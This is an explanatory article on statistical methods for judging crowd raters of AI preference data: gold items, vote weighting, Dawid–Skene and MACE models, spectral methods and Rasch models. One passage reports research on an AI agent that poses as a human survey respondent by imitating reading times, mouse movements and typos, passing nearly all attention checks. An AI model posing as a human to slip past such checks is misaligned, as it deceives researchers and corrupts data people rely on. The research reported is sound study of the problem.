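The short test screens out nearly everyone who guesses. It is much worse at distinguishing mediocre raters from good ones, and it rejects one in five raters who are right 80% of the time. Retakes weaken it further, since a rater with 60% accuracy has a 33% chance of passing within three attempts, even with new items each time.

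How much this matters depends on who applies. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 90 are weak and right 60% of the time, and ten are good and right 80% of the time. About eleven of the weak applicants and eight of the good ones will pass the 20-item test, so more than half of the new raters will be weak. Nine or ten of the good applicants will pass the 200-item test, and almost certainly none of the weak ones will.

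Rearranging the formula shows how many items a developer needs for a chosen margin:

$$n = \frac{3.84\,a(1-a)}{m^2}$$

If a rater is right 80% of the time, measuring their accuracy with a margin of error of 10 percentage points takes 62 gold items, and a margin of 5 points takes 246. Two raters who are right 75% and 80% of the time would each have to judge about 1,100 gold items for the difference between them to be detected by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of spotting a real difference).

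Hidden gold items help because they accumulate as a rater works. If one in ten comparisons is gold, a rater who does 500 will have judged 50 gold items, enough to estimate the rater's accuracy with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. But the developer pays for those 50 judgments without learning anything new about the outputs.

### Correcting labels instead of dismissing raters

Developers can also use gold items to decide how much to trust each vote. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for small payments. They collected ten labels per item on five language tasks that experts had already labeled, paying about $26 for 21,690 labels.

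From each rater's answers to gold items, they estimated a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true label. For a yes-or-no question, each vote then gets the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{P(\text{rater's answer if the truth is yes})}{P(\text{rater's answer if the truth is no})}$$

The developer adds up the weights and answers "yes" if the total is positive, assuming that both answers are equally common. When a rater has the same accuracy $a$ on both kinds of item, the size of the weight is $\ln(a/(1-a))$. This is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one of the former outvotes five of the latter. A rater who guesses gets zero weight, and the answers of a rater who is usually wrong count in reverse.

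A confusion matrix also shows habits that a single accuracy figure does not. For example, a rater might say "yes" to 95% of items where that is right and to 80% of items where it is wrong. This rater's "yes" has a weight of only 0.17, while the rare "no" has a weight of −1.39.

Compared with a simple majority vote, the weights raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points on putting events in order. These are good gains, but they relied on many gold items. In each round of testing, Snow and colleagues set aside 5% of the items and calculated the weights from the expert answers to all the others. Many raters had judged only 20 items, so their weights were based on at most 19 known answers. To stop such small samples from producing extreme weights, the researchers added an imaginary answer of each kind to every rater's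 record.

The method also assumes conditional independence, meaning that for a given true answer, one rater's errors are unrelated to another's. If several raters share a bias toward long replies, adding up their votes counts the same mistake several times.

### What gold items miss

Gold items with obvious answers are the easiest to write, but they do little to help a developer choose between competent raters. Two people may both get 98% of obvious comparisons right, while one gets 80% of the hard ones right and the other 55%. The developer needs to know how raters do on the hard comparisons, because that is where their work makes a difference.

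Establishing the answers to hard items takes a lot of work. *OSReward* (2026) tests whether reward models can tell if an AI agent completed a task on a computer. For its answer key, six graduate students in computer science first tried out the software. Three of them then judged each recording separately and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. The work took about 800 hours. Discussion seems to increase agreement. The OpenAI researchers who compared summaries agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing the comparisons.

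Gold answers can be wrong too. Snow and colleagues found one item where nine of ten raters disagreed with the expert label. The sentence was about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, and the experts had marked "president" as the head of a company. A developer who scored raters against that label would have penalized the nine who were right.

Raters can also learn to recognize gold items. A developer has few of them and reuses them, so they turn up more often than ordinary items. If each rater gets 20 gold items from a pool of 50, any two raters will share about eight of them, and perhaps no ordinary items. For *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in that pools what raters see and flags likely gold items. People who used it spent longer on the flagged items but didn't neglect the others, so the overall quality of their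 work rose. Raters who set out to cheat might behave differently.

Gold items may work better when raters know about them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* compared several standard ways of improving the work of people who drew boxes around objects in images. The only one that raised quality was using gold items openly and giving raters regular feedback on their accuracy, which turns the test into a form of training.

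When a test uses the researchers' own choices as the answer key, it selects people who think like the researchers. OpenAI's 2022 screening did this openly for sensitive content, which included political and judgmental text. An attentive applicant could fail because they were offended by different things than the researchers were. Adding test items doesn't fix this, because a longer test only measures agreement with the researchers more precisely.

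### Raters who ask an AI

All these checks assume that the person taking the test does the work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that people paid to summarize medical abstracts on MTurk used AI to help write 33% to 46% of the summaries. The study had only 46 summaries, so the true share could have been as low as 20% or as high as 61%. A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), put the share at about 30% on Prolific, a similar website aimed at researchers. Asking people directly not to use AI, and showing the abstract as an image that they couldn't copy, cut the estimate from 28% to 16%. Self-reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 people caught by strong evidence, such as text pasted from ChatGPT, admitted using AI.

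By the summer of 2025, suspected AI use varied greatly by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk, admitting only people whose past work had an approval rate above 98%. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk of using AI. Their evidence was indirect, mainly that participants copied the questions and pasted in long answers, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. A high approval rate doesn't guarantee that a person does their own work.

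Several traditional checks did badly in this study. Suspected AI users, if anything, took longer than others, so screening out fast workers would have missed them. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced suspected AI use, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. A comprehension question worked better. 67% of suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of the others. The AI models that Xu and Malkin tried all answered it correctly, so the suspected AI users who got it wrong had probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading them.

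It is hard to say how common AI use is among people who produce preference labels, because these studies looked at writing. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for written answers said they had noticed AI-generated ones, most often from the writing style. A preference label is only a click, so if a rater photographs the screen, asks a chatbot which reply is better and clicks on its choice, the label will look like any other.

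Gold items might even reward raters who secretly use AI. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers labeled texts with copying disabled and bot detection on. They agreed with other human raters less often than AI models did. A worker who secretly passed such questions to a model could score higher on agreement, and perhaps on gold items too. The developer would then keep that worker and pay human wages for labels produced by a model.

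It is sometimes reasonable for raters to use AI. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers gave raters search engines and leading AI models. The resulting labels improved the reward model's score by 3.2 points, compared with 1.1 points when raters had only written guidance and notes on each comparison. Such help makes sense for checking whether a reply is correct, but it defeats the purpose when the developer wants to know what people like. Raters who consult the same model will also share its mistakes.

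### AI agents that pose as people

An AI agent can also do the whole job with no person involved. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that gives a language model an invented identity and a record of its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, so these checks are now better at catching careless people than at catching AI agents.

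Evidence from 2026 suggests that such agents weren't yet common. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, which found signs of AI in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but in 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Gordon suspects that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts that click at random, because they showed poor comprehension, while real chatbots did better than people on the same survey.

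Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, which outsiders can't test. The detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But as with gold items, a perfect score doesn't rule out errors. With only 124 people tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, enough to account for all the responses flagged at the twelve companies. Catching five known agents also doesn't show that the detector would catch one designed to evade it.

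*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) points out that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks each account's devices and behavior over time. Westwood showed only the first. (Gordon co-wrote the reply, and Rothschild has advised Prolific.) The distinction matters for AI developers because their raters often work on the same project for weeks. A 2026 review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, likewise puts the risk lowest where somebody supervises participants or verifies their identity, but adds that nobody has independently tested the platforms' defenses against determined attackers.

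Ordinary fraud may be the bigger problem for now. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes online groups where people trade tips for getting into surveys and sell each other MTurk accounts. In Xu and Malkin's study, 41% of MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, while no Prolific participants did. If one person controls several accounts, they will look very reliable to a developer who checks only whether raters agree.

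## Can a latent-class model find reliable raters without knowing the answers?

Gold items are expensive, but a developer can sometimes estimate each rater's accuracy without them, using the pattern of agreement among raters. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to do this for medical records, which contain errors, when the patient's "true" answers are unknown. Their method is a latent-class model, which treats the correct label as an unseen category and infers it together with each rater's error rates.

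A latent-class model can find reliable raters without knowing the answers, even though identifying either the good raters or the right answers seems to require knowing the other. A small example shows why this can work.

### Three raters and no answer key

Suppose three raters compare the same 1,000 pairs of replies, and exactly one reply in each pair is correct. Rater 1 is right 90% of the time, raters 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time, and all three err independently. The developer sees only their choices.

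Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so Rater 1 agrees with each of the others on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of pairs. Raters 2 and 3 agree with each other on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

The next step is to rescale these rates so that coin-flipping gives 0 and perfection gives 1. An agreement rate $c$ becomes $2c-1$, and an accuracy $p$ becomes $2p-1$. On this scale, the agreement between two raters is simply the product of their accuracies:

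$$2c_{12}-1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

The three agreement rates become 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If we multiply the two that involve rater 1 and divide by the third, the other raters' accuracies cancel out:

$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{0.16\times 0.16}{0.04}=0.64$$

So $2p_1-1$ is 0.8, and rater 1's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 0.6 for each of the other two. Average agreement alone would barely show this 30-point gap, since rater 1 agrees with the others 58% of the time on average, and raters 2 and 3 each do so 55% of the time.

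The developer can now estimate which reply is correct when raters disagree. Suppose rater 1 picks reply A and the other two pick B. If A is correct, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is correct is 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 0.8, even though the majority chose B. Over all 1,000 pairs, a majority vote would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 90% for following rater 1.

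These calculations use exact agreement rates, which no developer has. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, raters 2 and 3 might agree on anything from 49% to 55%. At 55%, the formula would put rater 1's accuracy at only 75%. At 51%, it would give an impossible 107%. The estimate is much steadier if the other raters are good. If raters 2 and 3 were right 80% of the time, sampling error in their agreement would move the estimate for rater 1 only between about 87% and 94%. The method therefore requires the most data when many raters are weak, which is also when a developer most needs it.

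### The full Dawid–Skene model

The calculation above assumes two possible labels and one accuracy for each rater. Dawid and Skene's model allows any number of labels, lets raters be better at some kinds of item than at others, and doesn't require everyone to judge everything. It has two sets of unknowns:

- $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$.
- $\theta^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives label $l$ when the true label is $k$. Together, these probabilities make up the rater's confusion matrix.

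If we knew that an item's true label was $k$, the probability of all the labels it received would be the product of the raters' individual probabilities. (Multiplying them is only valid under conditional independence.) Since we don't know the true label, we add up this product over every possible $k$, weighted by how common $k$ is. For a dataset of $N$ items, the probability of everything the raters did is then

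$$L=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{k}\pi_k\prod_{j}\theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave item $i$, and the last product covers only the raters who judged that item. $L$ is called the likelihood, and the best estimates are the values of $\pi$ and $\theta$ that make it as large as possible.

No simple formula gives those values, so Dawid and Skene used the EM (expectation–maximization) algorithm, which alternates between two easier problems. It usually starts from a majority vote.

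In the E-step, we take the current confusion matrices as correct and calculate the probability $q_{ik}$ that item $i$ has true label $k$:

$$q_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j\theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m\prod_j\theta^{(j)}_{m,\,y_{ij}}}$$

This is the calculation that gave reply A a probability of 0.8.

In the M-step, we take those probabilities as correct and recalculate the confusion matrices, much as we would from gold items. The difference is that each item now counts partly toward each possible label:

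$$\theta^{(j)}_{kl}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l}q_{ik}}{\sum_{i\ \text{judged by}\ j}q_{ik}},\qquad \pi_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_{ik}$$

For example, if an item has an 80% chance of being an A, it adds 0.8 to a rater's record on A items and 0.2 to the record on B items. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

In a sample that matches the expected rates exactly, all three raters agree on 340 pairs, rater 1 is outvoted on 180, and raters 2 and 3 are each outvoted on 240. Each reply in a pair is correct equally often.

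| | Rater 1's estimated accuracy | Raters 2 and 3 | Chance that rater 1 is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (majority vote) | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| After 1 round | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| After 2 rounds | 77% | 67% | 45% |
| After 5 rounds | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| At the end | 90% | 60% | 80% |

At first, all three raters look accurate, because each one's vote helped decide the majority. The algorithm then lowers its estimates of their accuracy, but it lowers those for raters 2 and 3 more, because they often disagree with each other. After five rounds, rater 1's vote outweighs the other two combined. Getting within one percentage point of the correct accuracies takes several hundred rounds, so Dawid and Skene's description of EM as "slow but sure" fits this case. If raters 2 and 3 were right 80% of the time, two rounds would be enough.

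Each round of EM improves the fit or leaves it unchanged. But Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) that the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. The result can therefore depend on the starting point.

### What the labels must contain

Two raters are not enough to determine how reliable each one is. An agreement rate of 58% fits equally well whether one rater is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, or both are right 70% of the time.

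Three raters can be enough to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the answers. With two possible labels, each rater has two error rates, one for each true label. Three raters therefore have six error rates, and the share of items with a given true label is the seventh unknown. Three raters can label an item in eight different ways, and the frequencies of those eight outcomes must add up to 100%, so seven of them are independent, just enough to solve for the seven unknowns. Two raters provide only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

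Groups of three raters have to share many items before those frequencies are precise, especially when there are many possible labels. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can instead use counts for pairs of raters, which need less data. The paper's simplest method works if, for each label, some rater almost never uses that label wrongly. The developer doesn't have to know who these raters are, but every other rater must share items with them. Giving every pair of raters some items in common is one way to ensure this.

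If only one person rates each comparison in a preference dataset, a latent-class model has no agreement to analyze. HelpSteer3-Preference has several raters per comparison, but so many people shared the work that each rated only about 19 to 32 comparisons on average. That is too few to measure a rater's accuracy well even with an answer key, and inferring the answers makes the estimate less certain.

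The raters' errors must also be conditionally independent, because the model counts agreement that comes from a shared habit as evidence of accuracy.

Finally, raters must mostly do better than chance. The square root of 0.64 can be 0.8 or −0.8, and the negative root describes three raters who are right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time. They would produce the same agreement rates. Reversing every inferred answer along with every confusion matrix also leaves the likelihood unchanged. Starting EM from a majority vote usually leads to the version in which the majority tends to be right, which is reasonable for most tasks but not if a question misleads most people. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, proved that as a crowd grows, the majority vote approaches perfect accuracy if the raters' average accuracy is above chance and, when there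 are two labels, approaches zero accuracy if the average is below chance.

A few gold items can settle which version is right. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) used about five per label in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*. This takes far fewer items than measuring one rater's accuracy, because they only have to show which inferred category corresponds to which label.

### How much detail to estimate for each rater

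There is often too little data to estimate a full confusion matrix for each rater. With $K$ possible labels, each matrix has $K(K-1)$ separate numbers to estimate. On the eight-point preference scale that Anthropic once used, that would be 56 numbers per rater, and many raters don't judge 56 items.

The one-coin model reduces this to a single number, the rater's accuracy, as if the rater flipped the same weighted coin for every item and answered correctly on heads. The two-coin model has a separate coin for each true label, so it can represent a habit such as choosing "safe" too readily. When there are only two labels, it is the same as the full Dawid–Skene model.

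For preference labels, what a two-coin model can detect depends on how the developer codes the choices. If the two labels are "left" and "right", the model can pick up a rater's habit of clicking on the left. If they are "longer" and "shorter", it can pick up a personal preference for long replies. A one-coin model would miss both, and simply record a lower accuracy. (A method called RGPO applies the Dawid–Skene model to preference labels.)

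Both versions assume that a rater's error rates are the same for every item with a given true label. Other models add a difficulty for each item, which means estimating even more numbers.

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Dirk Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, concentrates on raters who answer without reading. As Paun and colleagues describe it, the model assumes that a rater does one of two things with each item. With probability $s$, the rater gives the true label. Otherwise, the rater ignores the item and picks label $l$ with probability $h_l$, according to personal habit. The chance of giving label $l$ when the truth is $k$ is then

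$$P(l\mid k)=\begin{cases}s+(1-s)\,h_l & \text{if } l=k\\(1-s)\,h_l & \text{if } l\neq k\end{cases}$$

A rater might read half of the comparisons and, on the rest, click on the left-hand reply 90% of the time. This person will be right on 95% of comparisons where the left-hand reply is correct, but on only 55% of the others. MACE can separate how often the rater skips the reading from which reply they then choose, giving $s=0.5$ and a strong habit of choosing the left.

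Paun and colleagues tested this on Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players classify phrases in a text, for example as referring to something new or something already mentioned. Seven players had confessed to spamming, and the researchers also had a list of 19 good, established players. One of the spammers had labeled nearly everything "new". For this player, MACE estimated $s$ at 0 and the probability of the habitual answer "new" at 99%. For one of the good players, it estimated $s$ at 0.92.

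Accuracy alone would not have identified all the spammers. "New" is the right answer for most phrases in typical texts of this kind, so a player who always gives it can do fairly well. Half of the confessed spammers were more than 55% accurate and the best was about 74% accurate, while the weakest good player was only about 59% accurate. In the Dawid–Skene model, a player who gives the same label to everything has no effect on the inferred answer, because that label is equally probable under every possible truth and so cancels out of the E-step.

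MACE is simple, but it treats every mistake as inattention. The good player wrongly gave the label "new" to 21% of phrases that describe a property, probably because the two kinds of phrase look alike. A confusion matrix shows this specific weakness. In MACE, a rater's mistakes don't depend on the true label, so a conscientious rater who mixes up two similar categories looks like someone who sometimes doesn't read.

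A model can also estimate each rater's confusion matrix together with a typical matrix for the whole group, pulling the estimates for raters with few labels toward the typical one. This generally helps when data is scarce, but it assumes that raters vary around a single typical level. In Phrase Detectives, a few skilled players did most of the annotation and many much weaker players did the rest. The model with the group matrix got 89% of the answers right, compared with 94% for the ordinary Dawid–Skene model.

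### Weighted votes and spectral methods

Once the developer has estimated the raters' accuracies, finding the most probable answer amounts to taking a weighted vote. Li and Yu show that if each rater has a single accuracy $p$ and all $K$ labels are equally common, the best possible weights are

$$w=\ln\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

With two labels, this is the weight that Snow and colleagues calculated from gold items.

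With three raters and two labels, weighting changes the result only when one rater's weight exceeds the other two combined. A rater who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39 and outvotes two colleagues who are as accurate as each other only if each is right less than two-thirds of the time. For three raters who are right 80%, 75% and 70% of the time, the weighted vote and the majority vote always agree. Developers who have already screened out the worst raters can therefore expect few labels to change. They can still use the weights to identify doubtful answers. Paun and colleagues found that dropping the items their models were least confident about raised accuracy on all the datasets where they tried it, and a developer could send such items to more raters instead.

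The logarithm makes these weights risky when accuracy is only an estimate. A rater who happens to match the inferred answers on ten out of ten items has an estimated accuracy of 100% and so gets infinite weight. Li and Yu propose the less extreme weight $Kp-1$, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. With two labels, the weight is $2p-1$, which never exceeds 1. Their method takes a majority vote, measures how often each rater matches the result, recalculates the weights, and takes a weighted vote. It repeats the last three steps until the answers stop changing.

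This procedure is fast, but it can get stuck. With the three raters from the example, the majority vote gives accuracies of 82%, 76% and 76%, which give weights of 0.64, 0.52 and 0.52. Raters 2 and 3 still outvote rater 1, so the second vote is the same as the first and the method stops. EM avoids this by treating the majority's answer as uncertain. It starts with a 31% chance that rater 1 is right when outvoted, which is enough to change the estimates.

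Spectral methods avoid this step-by-step guessing. In the version for two labels and one coin per rater, the developer takes each pair of items and subtracts the number of raters who gave them different labels from the number who gave them the same label. Raters who are better than chance tend to give the same label to items with the same true answer, so the results are mostly positive for those pairs and mostly negative for pairs with different answers. The developer arranges the results in a table and calculates its leading eigenvector, a list with one number per item that captures the strongest pattern in the table. Items with positive numbers form one group and items with negative numbers the other. As before, the developer needs another way to tell which label belongs to which group.

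The original spectral method requires every rater to label every item, and it can fail when they don't. Ibrahim and colleagues' 2024 survey reproduces a comparison that includes Snow and colleagues' data on whether one sentence follows from another, where the average rater had labeled only 49 of 800 items. The original method got 49% of the answers wrong, no better than guessing, while a majority vote got 10% wrong and a version designed for incomplete data got 9% wrong. Using a different spectral method only to choose EM's starting point reduced the error rate to 7.1%, but EM with an ordinary start did almost as well, at 7.3%.

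### Tests on data with known answers

The best check on these methods is to run them without the answers and compare the results with an answer key. Paun and colleagues did this for six models on four datasets. Three of the datasets come from Snow and colleagues, with ten labels per item, and the fourth is Phrase Detectives. Paun's team estimated each rater's accuracy by how often the rater's labels matched the answers a method inferred. The same estimate can be made with majority vote, so the comparison is fair. The table shows the correlations between estimated and true accuracy across raters.

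| Task | Raters | Answers right: majority vote | Answers right: Dawid–Skene | Correlation: majority vote | Correlation: Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sense of a word | 34 | 99% | 99% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Putting events in order | 76 | 94% | 94% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 164 | 90% | 92% | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Phrase Detectives | 294 | 88% | 94% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

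The model had no advantage on the first two tasks. Nearly everyone who chose word senses was more than 95% accurate, so there were hardly any bad votes to discount. The model helped on the other two tasks, most of all in Phrase Detectives, where the players differed greatly in skill. For the 19 good players in that task, the correlation was 0.65 using majority vote and 0.99 using Dawid–Skene. MACE did about as well as Dawid–Skene at estimating raters' accuracy on all four tasks.

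These correlations are encouraging, but they don't show how well a rater will do on new items, because Paun and colleagues calculated both the estimated and the true accuracy from the same labels. Half of the Phrase Detectives players had labeled 13 phrases or fewer. If a model infers the right answers for those phrases, it will reproduce a player's score on them perfectly, even if the player was just lucky. A developer deciding which raters to keep needs to know how they will score on future work, which would require a test on separate items.

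The models recover a good part of the benefit of gold items on the sentence task. In the comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues reproduce, Dawid–Skene gained 3.1 points over majority vote without any expert answers, while Snow and colleagues gained 4.0 points with them. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers averaged over different numbers of raters. Dawid–Skene's gains were larger on two other tasks in the same comparison. It reduced errors from 21% to 12% on 108 bird images, and from 35% to 30% on about 19,000 judgments of whether a document was relevant to a search.

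Results on the sentence task also suggest that raters don't err independently. According to Li and Yu, the average rater on this task was right 84% of the time. A majority vote of ten independent raters with that accuracy would be right about 99% of the time, but the actual majority vote was right only 90% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from mistakes in the experts' labels. The rest probably comes from items that many raters get wrong together. Giving more weight to the better raters raised accuracy by only two or three percentage points.

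On one dataset, Dawid–Skene did worse than a majority vote. Seventeen raters judged whether the smiles in 159 photographs were Duchenne smiles, a kind usually associated with real enjoyment. The average rater was right only 65% of the time. Li and Yu found that some raters were good at one set of images and bad at the rest, while others showed the opposite pattern. Dawid–Skene cannot represent this, because it gives each rater the same error rates on every image with the same true label.

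Li and Yu simulated an example in which this misleads the model. One group of raters is right on 90% of the items in a first set and 60% in a second. Another group is right on 50% of the first set and 70% of the second. If the sets are the same size, the first group has the higher average accuracy, 75% against 60%, so the model gives its votes more than twice the weight on every item, even in the second set, where the other group is more accurate. A developer faces the same risk when the same people rate both code and medical advice. Fitting the model separately to each subject would help, but would leave fewer labels for each estimate.

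The simpler weighted vote made fewer errors than EM in this simulation and on the photographs. It also did better than both EM and majority vote, generally by at least four points, at rating how relevant web pages were to a search, a task where raters chose among five grades and were right only 37% of the time on average. With five grades, a full confusion matrix requires estimating 20 numbers per rater. The weighted vote estimates only one, so it was less likely to fit noise.

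How many people label each item also matters. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022), a paper from the data-quality company Cleanlab, compared several methods' rankings of raters with the raters' true accuracy. The raters had sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten categories. With about 50 labels per photograph, ranking raters by how often they matched the majority was already highly accurate, so a more complicated model could improve the ranking only a little.

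Few developers can afford 50 labels per item, so Goh and colleagues also built a harder dataset. They began with the 25 least accurate raters and added others, from worst to best, until every photograph had at least one label. Many photographs then had only one label, and methods that use only the labels became unreliable. Their own method, CROWDLAB, also uses the predictions of an AI image classifier trained on the majority labels. It gives one weight to each rater, based on agreement with other raters, and another to the classifier. In their tests, it was the best method overall at scoring raters' reliability.

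CROWDLAB also did well at finding labels that were probably wrong. Goh and colleagues counted the errors among the ten majority labels to which each method gave the lowest confidence scores. Errors were about 5 times as common as in a random sample with simple agreement, about 13 times with Dawid–Skene, and about 24 times with CROWDLAB. Simple agreement does badly here because a photograph with one label always has perfect agreement. A developer with only one or two preference labels per comparison could use a reward model in place of the image classifier, but if that reward model was trained on labels from the same raters, it may have learned their mistakes.

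## Can item response theory separate a rater's habits from an output's quality?

Two raters can rank replies in the same order and still score every reply differently because one is stricter. A latent-class model such as Dawid–Skene can represent that strictness only as a table of error rates, with 42 separate numbers per rater on a seven-point scale. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, places outputs and raters on continuous scales and predicts each rating from their positions.

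Exam marks have long depended on the examiner's strictness as well as the candidate's performance. In a clinical exam for physicians in the UK, doctors watch candidates examine patients and mark what they see. Strict examiners are known as hawks and lenient ones as doves, and a candidate who meets several hawks gets lower marks for the same performance. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (2006) used 142,030 marks from this exam to estimate each examiner's strictness separately from candidates' ability and the difficulty of each part of the exam.

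### The many-facet Rasch model

That analysis used the many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre introduced in 1989. The simplest version covers yes-or-no ratings, such as whether a reply is acceptable:

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j)}}$$

- $\theta_n$ is the quality of output $n$. (In the Dawid–Skene model, $\theta$ stood for error rates.)
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$. For example, "Is every statement correct?" is harder to satisfy than "Is it polite?"
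- $\rho_j$ is the severity of rater $j$.

The formula has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry model, except that the output competes against the rater's standard instead of another output.

Take an output of quality 0.5 and a question of difficulty 0. A lenient rater with a severity of −1 approves the output with probability 0.82, and a severe rater with a severity of +1 approves it with probability 0.38. Under the model, they give opposite verdicts 58% of the time, even though both are more likely to approve better outputs.

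In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues had 11,143 people answer ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. They argue that anyone who screens raters by agreement should expect severe and lenient raters to give different answers to the same comment, and should consider both reliable if each applies their own standard consistently.

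"Severity" always refers to giving lower scores, which is confusing when a high score means something bad. On a scale of hatefulness or harm, the "severe" rater reports the least of it.

For scales with more than two points, the model predicts each step up the scale:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score }k)}{P(\text{score }k-1)}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_k$$

The threshold $\tau_k$ measures how hard it is to get score $k$ instead of the score just below. The steps don't have to be equal, so moving from "good" to "excellent" can take a much larger improvement than moving from "poor" to "fair".

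### Centrality

Some raters keep to the middle of the scale, a habit known as centrality. The model can represent it by giving each rater their own thresholds. Here is an invented example with an output of quality 0.5 and two raters of average severity. The first rater has thresholds of −1, 0 and 1, and the second has thresholds of −3, 0 and 3:

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
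| First rater | 6% | 26% | 43% | 26% |
| Second rater | 1% | 36% | 59% | 5% |

The second rater chooses one of the two middle scores 94% of the time, compared with 68% for the first. Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate centrality, and their standard deviation is a common measure of it.

Thresholds can also expose a scale that doesn't work, even when raters agree. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer the same ten questions about hateful comments. The models agreed well on whether a comment called for violence, but their thresholds for that question were out of order, so some of the middle answers didn't mark a real step between the answers on either side.

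### Fit statistics

Severity and centrality are steady habits. Fit statistics look for erratic raters, whose verdicts the model fails to predict. For yes-or-no ratings, let $x_n$ be 1 if the rater approved output $n$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_n$ be the probability of approval that the model predicted. Over a rater's $N$ ratings,

$$\text{outfit}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\frac{(x_n-p_n)^2}{p_n(1-p_n)},\qquad \text{infit}=\frac{\sum_n(x_n-p_n)^2}{\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)}$$

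Infit and outfit are both about 1 for a rater whose verdicts vary as much as the model predicts, and higher when the verdicts are more surprising. A few very unlikely verdicts can raise outfit sharply, because rejecting an output that had a 95% chance of approval adds 19 to the sum used to calculate it. Infit gives such verdicts less weight. Suppose a rater judges 20 outputs that each had a 50% chance of approval and 20 that each had a 95% chance, and rejects three of the second group when the model predicted one. The rater's outfit is then 1.95 and the infit 1.30.

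Researchers often accept infit values from 0.5 to 1.5, or from 0.7 to 1.3 when the stakes are high. In *Interrogating the Construct of PRETCO-Oral*, a study of a spoken English test over four occasions, only one rater fell outside the broader range, with an infit of 1.68 on the last occasion. Three raters had infits below 0.7, which means their ratings were more predictable than the model implies. This can be a sign of centrality.

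In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (2025), Niu, Bradley and colleagues applied these tools to AI safety. They took five raters and 100 conversations from DICES, a dataset in which people try to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters answered six questions about each conversation with "no", "unsure" or "yes". Their severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66, so the odds of moving up a step were 12 times as high for the most lenient rater as for the most severe. Pairs of raters gave the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time. Yet every rater's infit was between 0.89 and 1.16, so Niu and colleagues concluded that each rater was consistent but they held different views of harm.

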